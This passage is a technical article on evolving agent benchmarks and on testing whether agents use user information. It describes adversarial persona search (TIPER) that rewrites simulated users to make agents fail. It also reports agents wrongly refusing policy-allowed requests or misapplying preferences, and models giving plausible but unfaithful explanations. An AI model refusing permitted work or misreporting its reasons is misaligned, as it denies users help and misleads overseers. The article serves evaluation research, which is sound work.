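When agents pass nearly every task in a benchmark, its scores no longer show which agent is better, and harder tasks are needed. Some researchers automate this by evolving the benchmark. A language model repeatedly writes new batches of tasks, each guided by the failures of current agents. Others keep the tasks fixed and evolve the simulated user who makes the request. Both approaches have exposed weaknesses that fixed tests missed. But agents also fail tasks that are broken, so a search for failures will collect these along with the hard tasks unless they are filtered out.

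### The loop

An evolutionary method repeats four steps:

1. Variation: a language model writes new candidates, usually by changing or imitating earlier ones.
2. Validity gate: programs, judges or trial runs reject broken candidates.
3. Scoring: current agents attempt the candidates.
4. Selection: the scores determine which candidates survive and which ones the model imitates in the next round.

Some systems instead score a candidate before they check it. TASTE's hardening step resembles one pass through the loop, but TASTE keeps a harder task whether or not agents fail it.

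For the dinner task, the model might move the note about the user's diet into an old message. If agents still book the noodle bar at eight, the model tries a different change in the next round. If they start booking the steakhouse, it moves more facts into old messages. But if the model also fills the noodle bar's last table by mistake, the task becomes impossible and every agent fails. Judged by scores alone, this would look like the best change so far, and only the validity gate can distinguish it from a change that makes the task harder but still solvable.

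### Household tasks with private facts

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the loop to test theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know. In each of its 300 tasks, a team of usually two or three agents works in a simulated house. Every task keeps agents out of some rooms, limits how many messages they can send, and gives each agent private facts, called secrets.

In one task, a team of agents has to put a picture frame on the right kitchen cabinet. The first knows which cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. The second knows where the frame is but can't enter the room it's in. The third can fetch the frame but knows neither fact. Each can send one message, so the first agent has to realize that its partners don't know the cabinet and tell one of them before they act. In the run Juneja and colleagues describe, it spent 15 turns on other jobs first. By then the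 second agent had guessed a cabinet, and the third had put the frame on the wrong one.

A coding agent writes the tasks. It starts with a formal goal in PDDL, a language for planning problems, and then derives the shared instructions and the secrets from it. The goal combines physical conditions with statements about knowledge, such as

*K*ₐ(*K*_b(the frame is on the cabinet))

which means that agent *a* knows that agent *b* knows where the frame is. The statements go up to three levels deep. Secrets may say what an agent knows but not how the team should coordinate. This rule matters a great deal. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed it, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could follow instructions instead of working out what their partners needed.

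Each task then goes through three checks. A program confirms that the goal is well formed, that the objects exist, and that the knowledge statements have the requested depth. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, score the task on eight criteria, including whether it needs every agent, and both must accept it. The researchers used two judges because GPT-5.2 rarely objected to secrets that gave away a strategy, while Kimi-K2.5 accepted restrictions that made no difference to the task.

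The last check is a trial run in which every agent sees all the secrets. If the team still fails, the problem is probably physical, such as an object that no agent can reach, and the pipeline rejects the task. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. The target model must also fail the task under normal conditions, when the secrets are private. On average, the pipeline made about 13 attempts for each task it kept, at a cost of about $9.70.

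New tasks evolve from old ones because the coding agent sees old tasks as examples. Tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard half of the benchmark and 90% for the hard half.

### Acting on knowledge and reporting it

Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times with seven models. At the end of each run, they also asked the agents direct questions about what their partners knew. These are the average scores, in percent:

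| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: questions | Hard: task completed | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
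| Mean | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the hard half, no model completed any task in all three runs, so every model's pass^3 was 0.0%. Juneja and colleagues compare this with the mean of 45.0% on the questions and conclude that models can often say what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because pass^3 is a much stricter measure than an average. The gap is still large when both are measured the same way. The average was 5.2% on the tasks and 45.0% on the questions, and pass^3 was 0.0% on the tasks and 2.5% to 37.5% on the questions.

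On the standard half, though, the two means are almost equal, and both Gemini models were better at completing the tasks than at answering the questions. A likely explanation is how the researchers made the hard tasks. They steered the generator towards tasks that models had failed to complete, but not towards harder questions. Scores on the questions in fact more than doubled. The gap on the hard half may therefore come partly from selection, so it is weaker evidence of a general difference between knowing and acting than it seems.

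The samples are also small. The paper gives 150 tasks for each half, but the reported percentages are consistent with about 40. A model that completed none of 40 tasks in all three runs could still have a true rate as high as 7%. Three of the models had missing runs, which counted as failures. All seven models date from May 2026 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best agents of December.

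### Whether the team needs the secrets

The trial run with all secrets revealed shows that the secrets are enough to solve the task, but not that the agents need them. A team might find the frame by searching the house, or guess the right cabinet. The target model must also fail under normal conditions, which is some evidence that the secrets matter, but one success and one failure could also differ by luck.

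A better check would be to run each task with messages switched off. If the team still passes, the task doesn't require communication. The instructions to the coding agent recommend something similar, which is to remove all messages from the intended solution and consider whether the agents could still reach the physical goals. But this is only a thought experiment by the task's author, and none of the three checks includes an actual run without messages.

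The grader checks only the physical conditions, so the score can also miss part of what the task was designed to test. If the goal is for the fridge to be open and for the first agent to know that it is open, the team passes as soon as the fridge is open. The statements about knowledge are used only for the questions at the end. A task can therefore contain a three-level statement without requiring any such reasoning to pass. Juneja and colleagues checked 50 tasks by hand and found the stated depth valid in 49, but they were checking whether an agent could see the fact for itself, not whether the team's success depends on that agent knowing it.

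This also complicates their analysis of failures. They attribute 37 of 40 sampled failures to poor coordination. In 8 of these, an agent did the physical work but didn't make sure that a partner knew. In their example, an agent opened the fridge and never mentioned it. Since the grader ignores who knows what, the agent's silence alone can't have caused the failure. Two turns before the end, the same agent reported that the team still needed to find a bottle, so the team may have failed because it hadn't found the bottle.

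### Building a task from a recorded solution

*Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to validity. Its system, TRACE, starts with a question from an existing benchmark. One agent studies the question and proposes ways to make it harder. A second agent follows the original solution, works in some of the proposals, and records every tool call and result. It writes the new question last, to fit the solution it has found.

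One example begins with a question about the name of Taylor Swift's debut album. The agent looks up a music video for a song on the album, identifies the male lead, and finds that he is also a musician. The new question asks for the title of his first album without naming him.

A validator then repeats the recorded solution step by step and checks that each tool returns the same result as before. It also reviews the logic and checks that the question has a single definite answer. Replay is good evidence that the solution works but weaker evidence about the question, because the validator follows a path that a solver would have to find. Another evolved question is about how much fish somebody can carry in "a full set" of containers made from five square metres of metal sheet. The solver has to infer how many containers make a set, because the question doesn't specify the number. Repeating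 the author's calculation would not show whether a careful solver could reasonably choose a different number.

Replay can't rule out a shorter route either. A model that remembers the actor from the music video can answer that question without looking anything up. TRACE therefore has another agent attempt each task without the recorded solution, and rejects the task if this agent reliably solves it. This removes tasks with shortcuts that the agent can find. But the agent will also fail a question whose recorded answer is wrong, so the filter keeps such questions, which makes the validator more important.

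TRACE lowered scores on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. GPT-5-Mini fell from 45.5% on the original questions to 26.0% after one round of evolution and 17.4% after two. Kimi-K2 fell least, from 25.5% to 19.2% and then 17.4%. On the hardest of GAIA's three levels, three of the four models did better after two rounds than on the original questions, although the percentages suggest that this level had only eight tasks. Two of the models also wrote longer answers to the evolved questions. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are harder and not just noisier, but ambiguous questions could also lead to longer answers.

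### Using a diagnosis to write the next tasks

*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives task writers a diagnosis of why agents failed. Its cybersecurity tasks have several scored stages, so the results show where agents get stuck. Judge models also read the runs to identify recurring mistakes and successful strategies. In one category, for example, agents had relied on untested assumptions about a protocol, so a task in the next round required them to work out the rule from public samples.

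EvoProbe has the most thorough screening process described here. The reference solution must pass, and the pipeline drops any task that a designated model solves completely. Agents then check trial runs for unintended shortcuts and for environment defects that could explain a failure. People make the final decision. Under the reviewers' instructions, a working reference solution is not enough, because the agent must also be able to obtain the necessary facts during a run. Over two rounds, 66 of 169 candidate tasks passed.

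The researchers then compared 18 tasks written with the diagnosis to 18 that the same three models had written without it. The mean score was 3.59 out of 10 with the diagnosis and 4.07 without it. All eight tested models scored lower on the tasks written with the diagnosis, though GPT-5.5 by only 0.04. The researchers had chosen the three task writers because their first tasks were the hardest. Some of that difficulty was probably luck, which would make their next tasks look easier, so this choice doesn't explain the drop. With 18 tasks in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

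### Evolving the simulated user

A fixed set of tasks can also become harder if the simulated user behaves differently. User simulators tend to be polite and consistent and to give information freely, because the language models behind them behave that way.

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, evolve a short Python program that writes personas. It starts with four kinds of behaviour (terseness, skepticism, frustration and ambiguity), and a language model rewrites the program to add, remove or refine them. The researchers select programs with this score:

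score = *λ*ₕ × human-likeness + *λ*_b × coverage

The two weights add up to one. Human-likeness is the probability, according to a classifier, that a conversation came from a real person. Coverage measures how well the personas span the range of behaviour in real conversations. It also discourages odd behaviour that the classifier wrongly rates as human. The agent's success isn't part of the score, so users don't score higher for making the task impossible.

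In a blind test, people judged the users evolved with Persona Policies to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the default simulated users. Training agents with the evolved users improved task success by 17% compared with training on default simulated users alone. These results make Persona Policies a good choice for estimating how well an agent will perform with ordinary customers.

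### Searching for the users an agent handles worst

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, search for personas that make a particular agent fail while the task stays valid. They call the method TIPER and state its aim as a constrained problem:

maximize the average over tasks of *J*(*p*₀) − *J*(*p*), subject to *ρ*(*p*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

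Here *p*₀ is the default user and *p* is the new persona. A run is valid if the simulated user kept to the assigned goal and facts. *J* is the agent's expected score in valid runs, and *ρ* is the share of runs that are valid. The new persona may therefore lower the agent's score by any amount, provided that nearly all runs remain valid.

The search uses three separate sets of tasks. The telecom tasks in the latest version of tau-bench are split into sets of 30, 30 and 54.

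- On the search set, a language model reads conversations between the agent and the current persona, looks for a weakness, and rewrites the persona to exploit it. One text check rejects personas that are unnatural, break the rules or mention details of a specific task. Another rejects near-copies of earlier personas. The new persona then has to produce a lower score than its parent on a small batch of tasks.
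- On the rank set, two judge models examine the runs that the agent failed. If more than 5% contain a serious error by the simulated user, the persona is out. With fewer than 20 failed runs, a single error is enough to reject it. The search keeps up to three personas, favouring ones that expose different failures, and finally chooses the one with the lowest average score.
- On the test set, the chosen persona faces new tasks. This is necessary because a persona that looks best among many candidates probably owes some of its success to luck.

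In one retail task, a customer wants to change the address and the laptop on one order and the watch on another. The evolved persona requests these changes one at a time but gives every detail before the agent acts. The agent wrongly decides that it can't change both the address and the laptop, and refuses a request that its policy allows. With the default customer, the same agent makes all three changes, which is good evidence that the task is possible and that the agent made the mistake.

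GPT-5.4's average score fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points, with a median drop of 16.1. When Xie and colleagues repeated the search for seven agents in four domains, scores fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 points. The drops are not statistically clear in 3 of the 12 settings and 8 of the 28 combinations, where the 95% confidence interval extends below zero.

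The effect also depends heavily on which model plays the persona. In the telecom tasks, with the same persona text and agent, the drop was 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 played the user, 4.9 with Claude Sonnet 5, and 4.3 with a DeepSeek model. A designer who adopts an evolved persona should therefore test it with more than one model, and use the same model to play the user in every evaluation.

Removing either safeguard made the method less effective. The telecom drop shrank from 25.3 points to 10.5 without the judges' gate and to 4.3 without the text check. Xie and colleagues suggest that without the checks, the search ends up with tricks that break the task or work only on particular tasks, and these don't carry over to the test set.

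The resulting score reflects performance with an unusually difficult user. On a measure of similarity to real conversations, the evolved personas scored slightly higher than the default simulator (73.1 against 67.5 for the airline), but well below real customers, who scored 90.7. The drop shows that a weakness exists but doesn't measure how often customers would trigger it.

### Simulators that reveal too much or too little

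A user simulator can spoil a test by giving away information that the agent should have to look up or ask for, or by withholding information that the agent can't get anywhere else. An example from Xie and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide what the simulator should reveal. The agent has to write a program that describes the weather, using thresholds that only the user knows. For example, wind below 5 counts as "gentle". The agent's first message asks several questions at once, including one about units and one about whether the user has specific thresholds.

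The default user replies with nearly all the rules, including their exact wording. The agent only has to turn them into code, so the run is a weak test of whether it can find out what a user wants. The evolved persona answers only the first part of a combined question, and says it doesn't know the units and just wants a simple phrase. The agent then chooses its own thresholds and fails.

Xie and colleagues count this as a fair failure because the agent could have learned the rules by asking another direct question. That is defensible, but the agent had already raised the subject, and "just a simple phrase" sounds like the answer of someone with no thresholds in mind, so a human programmer might have made the same choice.

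Simulated customers often make outright errors when nobody checks for them. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, an earlier test with skeptical, confused, impatient or incoherent customers. In 244 (28.0%), the simulated customer made an error serious enough to affect the task, most often by not following one of its requirements. For the evolved personas, they report the error rate in failed runs for eight comparisons, and it was at most 2.5% in each.

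That low rate depends partly on what the judges count as an error. For customer-service tasks, the judges are instructed to excuse a user who forgets to mention part of the request, on the grounds that people forget things. But if a customer wants to exchange two items and mentions only one, the agent has no way to know about the other. Human auditors offered some reassurance when they examined 150 failures that the judges had accepted, from five domains, and found the task intact in 148. In 143 of those, they could also identify a specific mistake by the agent.

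Designers can avoid many of these problems by listing in advance where the agent should get each fact. In the dinner task, the work call is in the calendar and the diet is in the assistant's notes, so the simulated user should mention neither. If the booking also needed a party size that appears nowhere on the phone, the simulated user would have to provide it when the agent asks, even if the request is part of a longer question. A program or a judge can then check each conversation against the list.

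### How selection for failure collects broken tasks

The five systems differ in what they change and in what their selection favours:

| System | What varies | Main check on validity | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnactToM | Household tasks | A run with all secrets revealed | Tasks that target models fail |
| TRACE | Questions and their solutions | Replay of the recorded solution | Tasks that an agent without the solution can't reliably solve |
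| EvoProbe | Cybersecurity tasks | Trial runs and human review | Tasks that a designated model doesn't fully solve |
| Persona Policies | A program that writes personas | Fixed goals and facts | Users who resemble real people and cover their range |
| TIPER | A persona | Judges who read the failed runs | Users with whom the agent fails |

All but Persona Policies favour failure, and a small share of broken candidates can then become a large share of the result. Suppose that 5% of candidate tasks are broken and always fail, while agents fail valid tasks 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are broken and all 50 fail. Of the 950 valid ones, 285 fail. A designer who keeps the failures has 335 tasks, of which 15% are broken. In general, if a share *b* of the candidates is broken and agents fail a share *f* of the valid ones, the broken share of the failures is

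*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A check that catches four in five broken tasks and rejects no valid ones lets through 10 of the 50 broken tasks. The designer then keeps 295 failures, about 3% of them on broken tasks. TASTE's check was about this good on retail tasks.

The problem grows as agents improve, because they fail fewer valid tasks while the broken ones still always fail:

| Share of valid tasks that agents fail | Broken share without a gate | Broken share with the gate |
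|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 34% | 10% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |

Requiring several failures also raises the share of broken tasks. If the designer keeps only tasks that the agent fails three times in a row, and the agent has an independent 30% chance of failing a valid task on each attempt, only 2.7% of the valid tasks qualify. Two-thirds of the selected tasks are then broken without a gate, and 28% with one. Real valid tasks vary in difficulty, so the agent would fail more of them three times and the true shares of broken tasks would be lower. Those shares can still be large. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in most of the repeatedly failed tasks it reviewed.

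Repeating the loop can increase the share of broken tasks, since broken tasks become examples for the next round. Suppose that each round's candidates are broken as often as the examples they imitate, and that agents pass 70% of valid tasks. Without a gate, the broken share goes from 5% to 15% after one round and 37% after two. With a gate that catches a share *c* of the broken tasks, each round multiplies the odds that a task is broken by (1 − *c*) / *f*, where *f* is the share of valid tasks that agents fail. The odds shrink only if the gate catches broken tasks at a higher rate than agents pass valid ones (*c* > 1 − *f*). A gate that catches 80% of broken tasks is therefore enough when agents pass 70% of valid tasks, but not when they pass 95%.

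Keeping only the tasks that current agents fail removes the tasks they pass by using a shortcut. If agents pass the dinner task by booking the highest-rated restaurant, for example, this selection removes it. But a shortcut that current agents haven't found stays in the benchmark, and a later agent may find it.

Designers can test a gate before relying on it by adding deliberately broken tasks and counting how many it catches. They should also check some of the selected failures by hand, since broken tasks are most concentrated among them. Finally, they should report scores on a random sample of all tasks that passed the gate, because the selected failures show where agents are weak but not how often they fail the kind of task the generator writes.

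## How to test whether an agent used a piece of information

An agent can pass a carefully checked dinner task without opening the calendar or reading anything about the user, and the score doesn't show whether this happened. To find out whether the agent used a piece of information, the designer has to rerun the task with that information missing or changed and compare what the agent does. Although these comparisons are easy to set up, designers can easily misread them, because agents vary from run to run and changing the prompt can have side effects.

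### Need, access and effect

The question of whether an agent used the user's diet is really three questions:

- Need: can any agent pass the task more often than by chance without the information?
- Access: did this agent obtain the information during the run?
- Effect: did the information change what the agent did?

Need depends on the task, while access and effect can vary between runs. An agent can access the note about the diet without the note affecting its choice, for example if it opens the note and still books the highest-rated restaurant. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for stored memories and notes that a record's presence in the agent's context doesn't show that the agent used it.

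An agent can retrieve the right information far more often than it acts on it. In a pipeline that Shin and colleagues built for AdaptArena, the agent retrieved the right past session 72% of the time, but its actions matched the user's preference only 23% to 30% of the time. For preferences about filtering products, the figures were 75% and 3%.

Each test answers only some of these questions:

| Test | What the designer changes | What it helps to establish |
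|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | Nothing | How much the agent's actions vary anyway |
| Removal | Takes one source away | Need, and whether the source affects the score |
| Scramble | Replaces the source with irrelevant text of the same form and length | Whether the facts mattered, or only the changed prompt |
| Swap | Replaces the source with one that changes the right action | Effect |
| Reading the trajectory | Nothing | Access |

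These tests work only if the information has a visible effect. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark of assistants' memory, requires every fact that a task supposedly depends on to appear in an answer, a tool call, a field of a document or the final state of an app. It removes or resamples any that don't. In the dinner example, the diet determines the restaurant and the work call determines the time, so a tester can check both in the booking.

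### The best constant answer

Before running anything, the designer should work out how well an agent could do by giving the same answer every time. This is the score that the commonest-answer agent approaches in practice:

best constant answer = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of P(*a* is right)

How often the best constant answer is right depends on how common each persona or state is in the benchmark. If users have four equally common preferences and each calls for a different restaurant, the best constant answer is right 25% of the time. If one preference covers 70% of users, it is right 70% of the time. A score of 72% would therefore be strong evidence that the agent used the preference in the first benchmark, but almost no evidence in the second. Personas with the same right answer count together, so if one restaurant suits two of the four equally common preferences, the best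 constant answer is right 50% of the time.

When the agent still has some of the information, the designer should find the best answer for each thing the agent might see and average their scores. For an agent with only the calendar in the original dinner task, this average is a third.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether an assistant should store a proposed memory about a user. The method agreed with users' own decisions 75.2% of the time, but a program that stored everything would have agreed 72.2% of the time, because users wanted to store that share of the benchmark's memories. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on memories users wanted to store and the accuracy on those they didn't. The method scored 64.2% on this measure, compared with 50% for storing everything, which is better evidence that it can tell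 the two kinds of memory apart.

### How much changes when nothing changes

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. A removal test with one run per condition could therefore show a drop of several points even if the information had no effect.

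Results on single tasks vary far more between runs than total scores do. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, ran one agent five times. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. A designer who wants to know whether one task needs the calendar must repeat that task several times under each condition.

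### Taking information away

In a removal test, the request, the tools and the starting state stay the same except for one source. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tests each memory by comparing the score with it, without it and with an altered version:

utility = score with the memory − score without it

stability = score with the memory − score with the altered memory

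He accepts a memory if its utility is positive and its stability is zero or higher. A tester who scrambles the memory should require stability above zero. If the agent does equally well with the scrambled version, stability is zero, and something other than the facts in the memory probably explains the gain.

The scrambled version is necessary because removal can leave an odd prompt. An instruction to follow the user's profile makes little sense with no profile below it, and the agent may stop to ask for one. *PsyAgent* (2026), which builds agents that play characters with set psychological profiles, replaced the profile's content but kept its format and length. This showed that a shorter prompt alone did not explain the lower scores. However, the replacement came from a mismatched profile, so it may have added contradictory cues. Irrelevant text avoids that problem. For example, the dinner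 user's note could list favourite films instead of the diet and the budget.

Removing state takes similar care. An empty calendar still gives the agent information, because the agent will reasonably conclude that the user is free all evening. An error message may lead the agent to give up. The cleanest method is to remove the calendar tool and every mention of it but keep the list of free tables, which the instruction-only agent also gets.

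The designer must also remove every copy of the fact at the same time, such as both the note about the user's diet and the history of meatless orders. Deleting only one may not affect the agent's performance, even when deleting both lowers it substantially.

Testers can also remove information in the middle of a run. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from the ten results of a search, keeps the earlier steps unchanged and lets the agent continue from there. This isolates the effect of that document at that point in the run. Since the agent might have continued differently anyway, the comparison should include replays with nothing deleted.

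### Two sources at once

If a task is supposed to need both the persona and the state, the designer should test all four combinations of keeping or swapping each one. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) did this by giving each of two simulated characters its own persona or the other's, and its own memory or the other's. The same design works if the information is removed instead of swapped.

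Suppose that an agent attempts 200 tasks like the dinner under each condition. All figures in this example are invented:

| | With the user's persona | Without the persona |
|---|---|---|
| With the calendar | 72% (144 tasks) | 60% (120 tasks) |
| Without the calendar | 41% (82 tasks) | 38% (76 tasks) |

The persona adds 72 − 60 = 12 points when the agent has the calendar, but only 41 − 38 = 3 points when it doesn't. The calendar adds 72 − 41 = 31 points with the persona and 60 − 38 = 22 points without it. The difference between the two persona effects is the interaction:

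(72 − 60) − (41 − 38) = 9 points

The calendar effects give the same result, 31 − 22 = 9. A positive interaction means each source raises the score more when the agent also has the other. That makes sense for the dinner, since knowing the right restaurant helps less if the agent books it during the work call. But an interaction combines the errors of four scores. If the four sets of runs were independent, its standard error would be about 7 points, so these results don't establish that the interaction is real.

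The most important figure for the designer is the 38%, the 76 tasks that the agent passed with neither source. If it would also pass all of those with both sources, they make up more than half of its 144 passes. If giving the same answer every time could also score about 38%, the agent may simply have a good default, and the designer should vary the right answers more. If that could score only 20%, the same as a random choice among five tables, the other 18 points must come from something else, such as a clue in the request or the order of the list.

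In the original dinner task, a perfect agent's pass rates were 100% with both sources, 33% with only the calendar, 50% with only the persona and 20% with neither. Removing the persona should therefore lower the pass rate by 67 points, and the interaction should be 100 − 33 − 50 + 20 = 37 points. The invented agent is not perfect, but it still passes 60% of the tasks without the persona, nearly twice the 33% expected of a perfect agent. Many of these tasks probably either don't need the persona or reveal it somewhere the designer overlooked.

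### Is the persona effect more than luck?

The drop from 144 passes to 120 could hide many different patterns. Because the agent attempted the same tasks both times, the designer can compare the results task by task:

| | Passed without the persona | Failed without the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the persona | 110 | 34 |
| Failed with the persona | 10 | 46 |

Only the 44 tasks whose results changed provide evidence about the direction of the effect; the other 156 had the same result both times. Without the persona, the agent failed 34 tasks it had passed with it and passed 10 it had failed. If the persona made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.0004 for a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 in either direction, so chance is a poor explanation.

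*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models for Yiddish, uses the same test and explains that pairing controls for the difficulty of each item. In the dinner example, the paired results give a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18 points for the persona effect. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would widen the interval to about 3 to 21 points.

Rerunning the agent with nothing changed also produces losses and gains, usually in similar numbers, so the 34 lost tasks are not a count of tasks on which the agent used the persona. The net loss of 24 is a better guide to the size of the effect. The test also assumes that the tasks are independent. If all 200 involve the same five users, one badly written persona could account for many of the losses, and the evidence is weaker than the probability suggests.

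### Swapping the information

A removal test shows that the agent does worse without the persona, but not that it follows what the persona contains. To test that, the designer replaces the persona with one that calls for a different booking and checks whether the agent makes that booking. Twin tasks use the same idea, and designers can swap any other fact in this way if they know the right action for it.

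Take a separate set of 200 tasks, all of which the agent has passed once. The designer reruns them unchanged, then runs them with a new persona. These figures are also invented:

| | Old right action | New right action | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the old persona | 170 | 6 | 24 |
| Run with the new persona | 50 | 120 | 30 |

After the swap, 150 of the 200 actions differ from the original (75%). The plain rerun changed 30 (15%), so not all of the 75% is due to the persona. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, correct for this by subtracting the average disagreement between repeated runs of the same version:

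excess change = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions

If repeated runs with the new persona also disagree 15% of the time, the excess disagreement after the swap is 75 − 15 = 60 percentage points. The direction of the change is even more informative, because the agent chose the new right action in 120 tasks after the swap, compared with 6 when nothing changed. This is strong evidence that the persona guided its choice. The 30 actions that fit neither persona barely exceed the 24 in the plain rerun, so they need no special explanation. In the 50 tasks where the action did not change, the agent may have ignored the new persona, found the old one somewhere else, or relied on a default.

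Xu and colleagues also show why a swap should change one thing at a time. They gave agents a log of past actions with the score each had earned, and asked them to choose the next action. An agent that picks action A might be following the scores, favouring the name A or taking the first record. Comparing runs with and without the log can't distinguish these explanations. When the researchers exchanged the scores between actions, GPT-6 Astra changed its choice in about 81% of cases after correction for noise. When they moved whole records, keeping each action with its score, it didn't change its choice in any case. Together, these results are good evidence that the model was following the scores.

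Text about a person can be replaced with text that is more or less similar to it. *Less Is Personal* (2026) first replaces a user's record with someone else's record that has similar content, then with a random person's record, and finally swaps the whole profile. The record with similar content is the most demanding test of whether the particular user matters, because a random profile may also change the topic. Even so, the paper doesn't treat the resulting difference as the causal effect of the user's identity.

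Swapping the persona can also make the task easier or harder. If the new user loves steak and the steakhouse is first on the list, an agent that takes the first option will appear to have followed the persona. If the new user's diet requires reading six menus, the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the persona. The designer can check for this by putting the relevant facts directly in the request for both versions. The pass rates should then be similar, and they should stay similar when half the tasks start with the new persona and swap to the old one.

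A change in the agent's action doesn't always mean that it used the information correctly. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked models to make the choices a described user would make. When they changed the user from risk-seeking to risk-averse, choices about unrelated things such as colour often changed too, even when the description said that the user had no preference. This happened in 38% to 76% of the simulated settings, depending on the model. The tester should therefore decide in advance which part of the action should change and check that the rest doesn't.

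Some tasks should also reward the agent for ignoring a preference when it doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues describe an assistant that helps plan a dinner for a vegetarian colleague, wrongly records that the user is vegetarian, and later refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether agents apply preferences in the wrong situations. The two versions of each task differ only in the situation, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. An agent that always applies the preference fails the other version.

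### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent that writes "I chose the noodle bar because you're vegetarian" may have chosen it for its rating. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which sounds reasonable to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its decision. The models Ren and colleagues tested could correctly report that the user had no colour preference and still change their own choice of colour.

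*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by changing one factor and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions a factor that changed the decision or omits one that didn't. In the dinner example, if the agent mentions the diet but makes the same booking after the diet is swapped, its explanation is unfaithful.

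Tool calls are better evidence than explanations because they show what the agent opened, but they don't establish that it affected the result. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents with and without access to what they had saved in earlier sessions, and also scored the records of each run for signs of the expected saving and retrieval. Two agent frameworks, Hermes and nanobot, both gained 0.13 from access, but scored 0.64 and 0.57 for those signs. The paper describes this second score as a signal, not causal proof, and suggests that future tests delete, replace or corrupt the saved item. Such changes work best together with records of tool calls. If a swap changes the booking and the trajectory contains the calendar entry, the tester knows both that the information had an effect and where the agent could have got it.

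### Keeping, repairing or dropping a task

In DolphinBench, Rathi and colleagues have a model attempt each task twice with the relevant messages supplied and twice without them. The model must pass both times with the messages and fail both times without them. The researchers read the failures to check that missing information caused them rather than a broken tool, and they revise or exclude tasks that don't meet the rule.

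This works well when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when the agent has to name one café out of many, but less well when the agent chooses among a few options. An agent that guesses right half the time will fail both runs a quarter of the time, so the rule would accept a quarter of such tasks. If the chance of a lucky guess is one in five, the agent will pass at least one run on 36% of sound tasks, and the rule would reject them.

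More runs and a threshold based on the best constant answer reduce both errors. With a one-in-five chance of guessing right, four or more passes in five runs would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. With a one-in-two chance, the designer needs about ten runs and a threshold of nine. The full procedure uses a capable agent and has four steps:

1. Put the intended facts directly in the prompt. If the agent usually fails, read the runs and repair any fault. If the task has no fault and a person or another agent can solve it, keep it as a hard task. If nobody can show a valid solution, drop it.
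2. Remove each source in turn, along with every copy of its facts, and confirm the result with irrelevant text in its place. If the agent passes more often than the threshold allows, find out how. Repair a leak, such as a clue in the request, and start again.
3. Swap each source. If the agent had the new facts and kept the old action, look for another copy of the old facts, a strong default or a grader that accepts both actions, and repair what you find.
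4. Keep the task if the agent passes with the facts, falls to about the level of the best constant answer without them, and follows the swap. Drop it if the only way to close a shortcut would change what the task is meant to test.

Repeated runs can't tell a leak from a lucky habit, because an agent that always books for eight o'clock will pass every run of a task where eight o'clock is correct. Dropping all tasks that can be passed by habit would create a new pattern, in which eight o'clock is never right. It is better to keep the task and score it together with its swapped version, as with twin tasks.

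The rule applies to tasks, not to the agents tested later. If a new agent ignores the persona in a task that has passed all four steps, the designer should keep the task and report the agent's failure.

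## Evidence on whether agents use the persona

The best-controlled recent experiment on this question tested chat assistants, which answer questions without operating apps. Most studies of agents that operate apps have weaker controls. Some remove half the task along with the persona, and others use the persona only to change how the request is worded or what is on the screen.

### Why a scrambled profile matters

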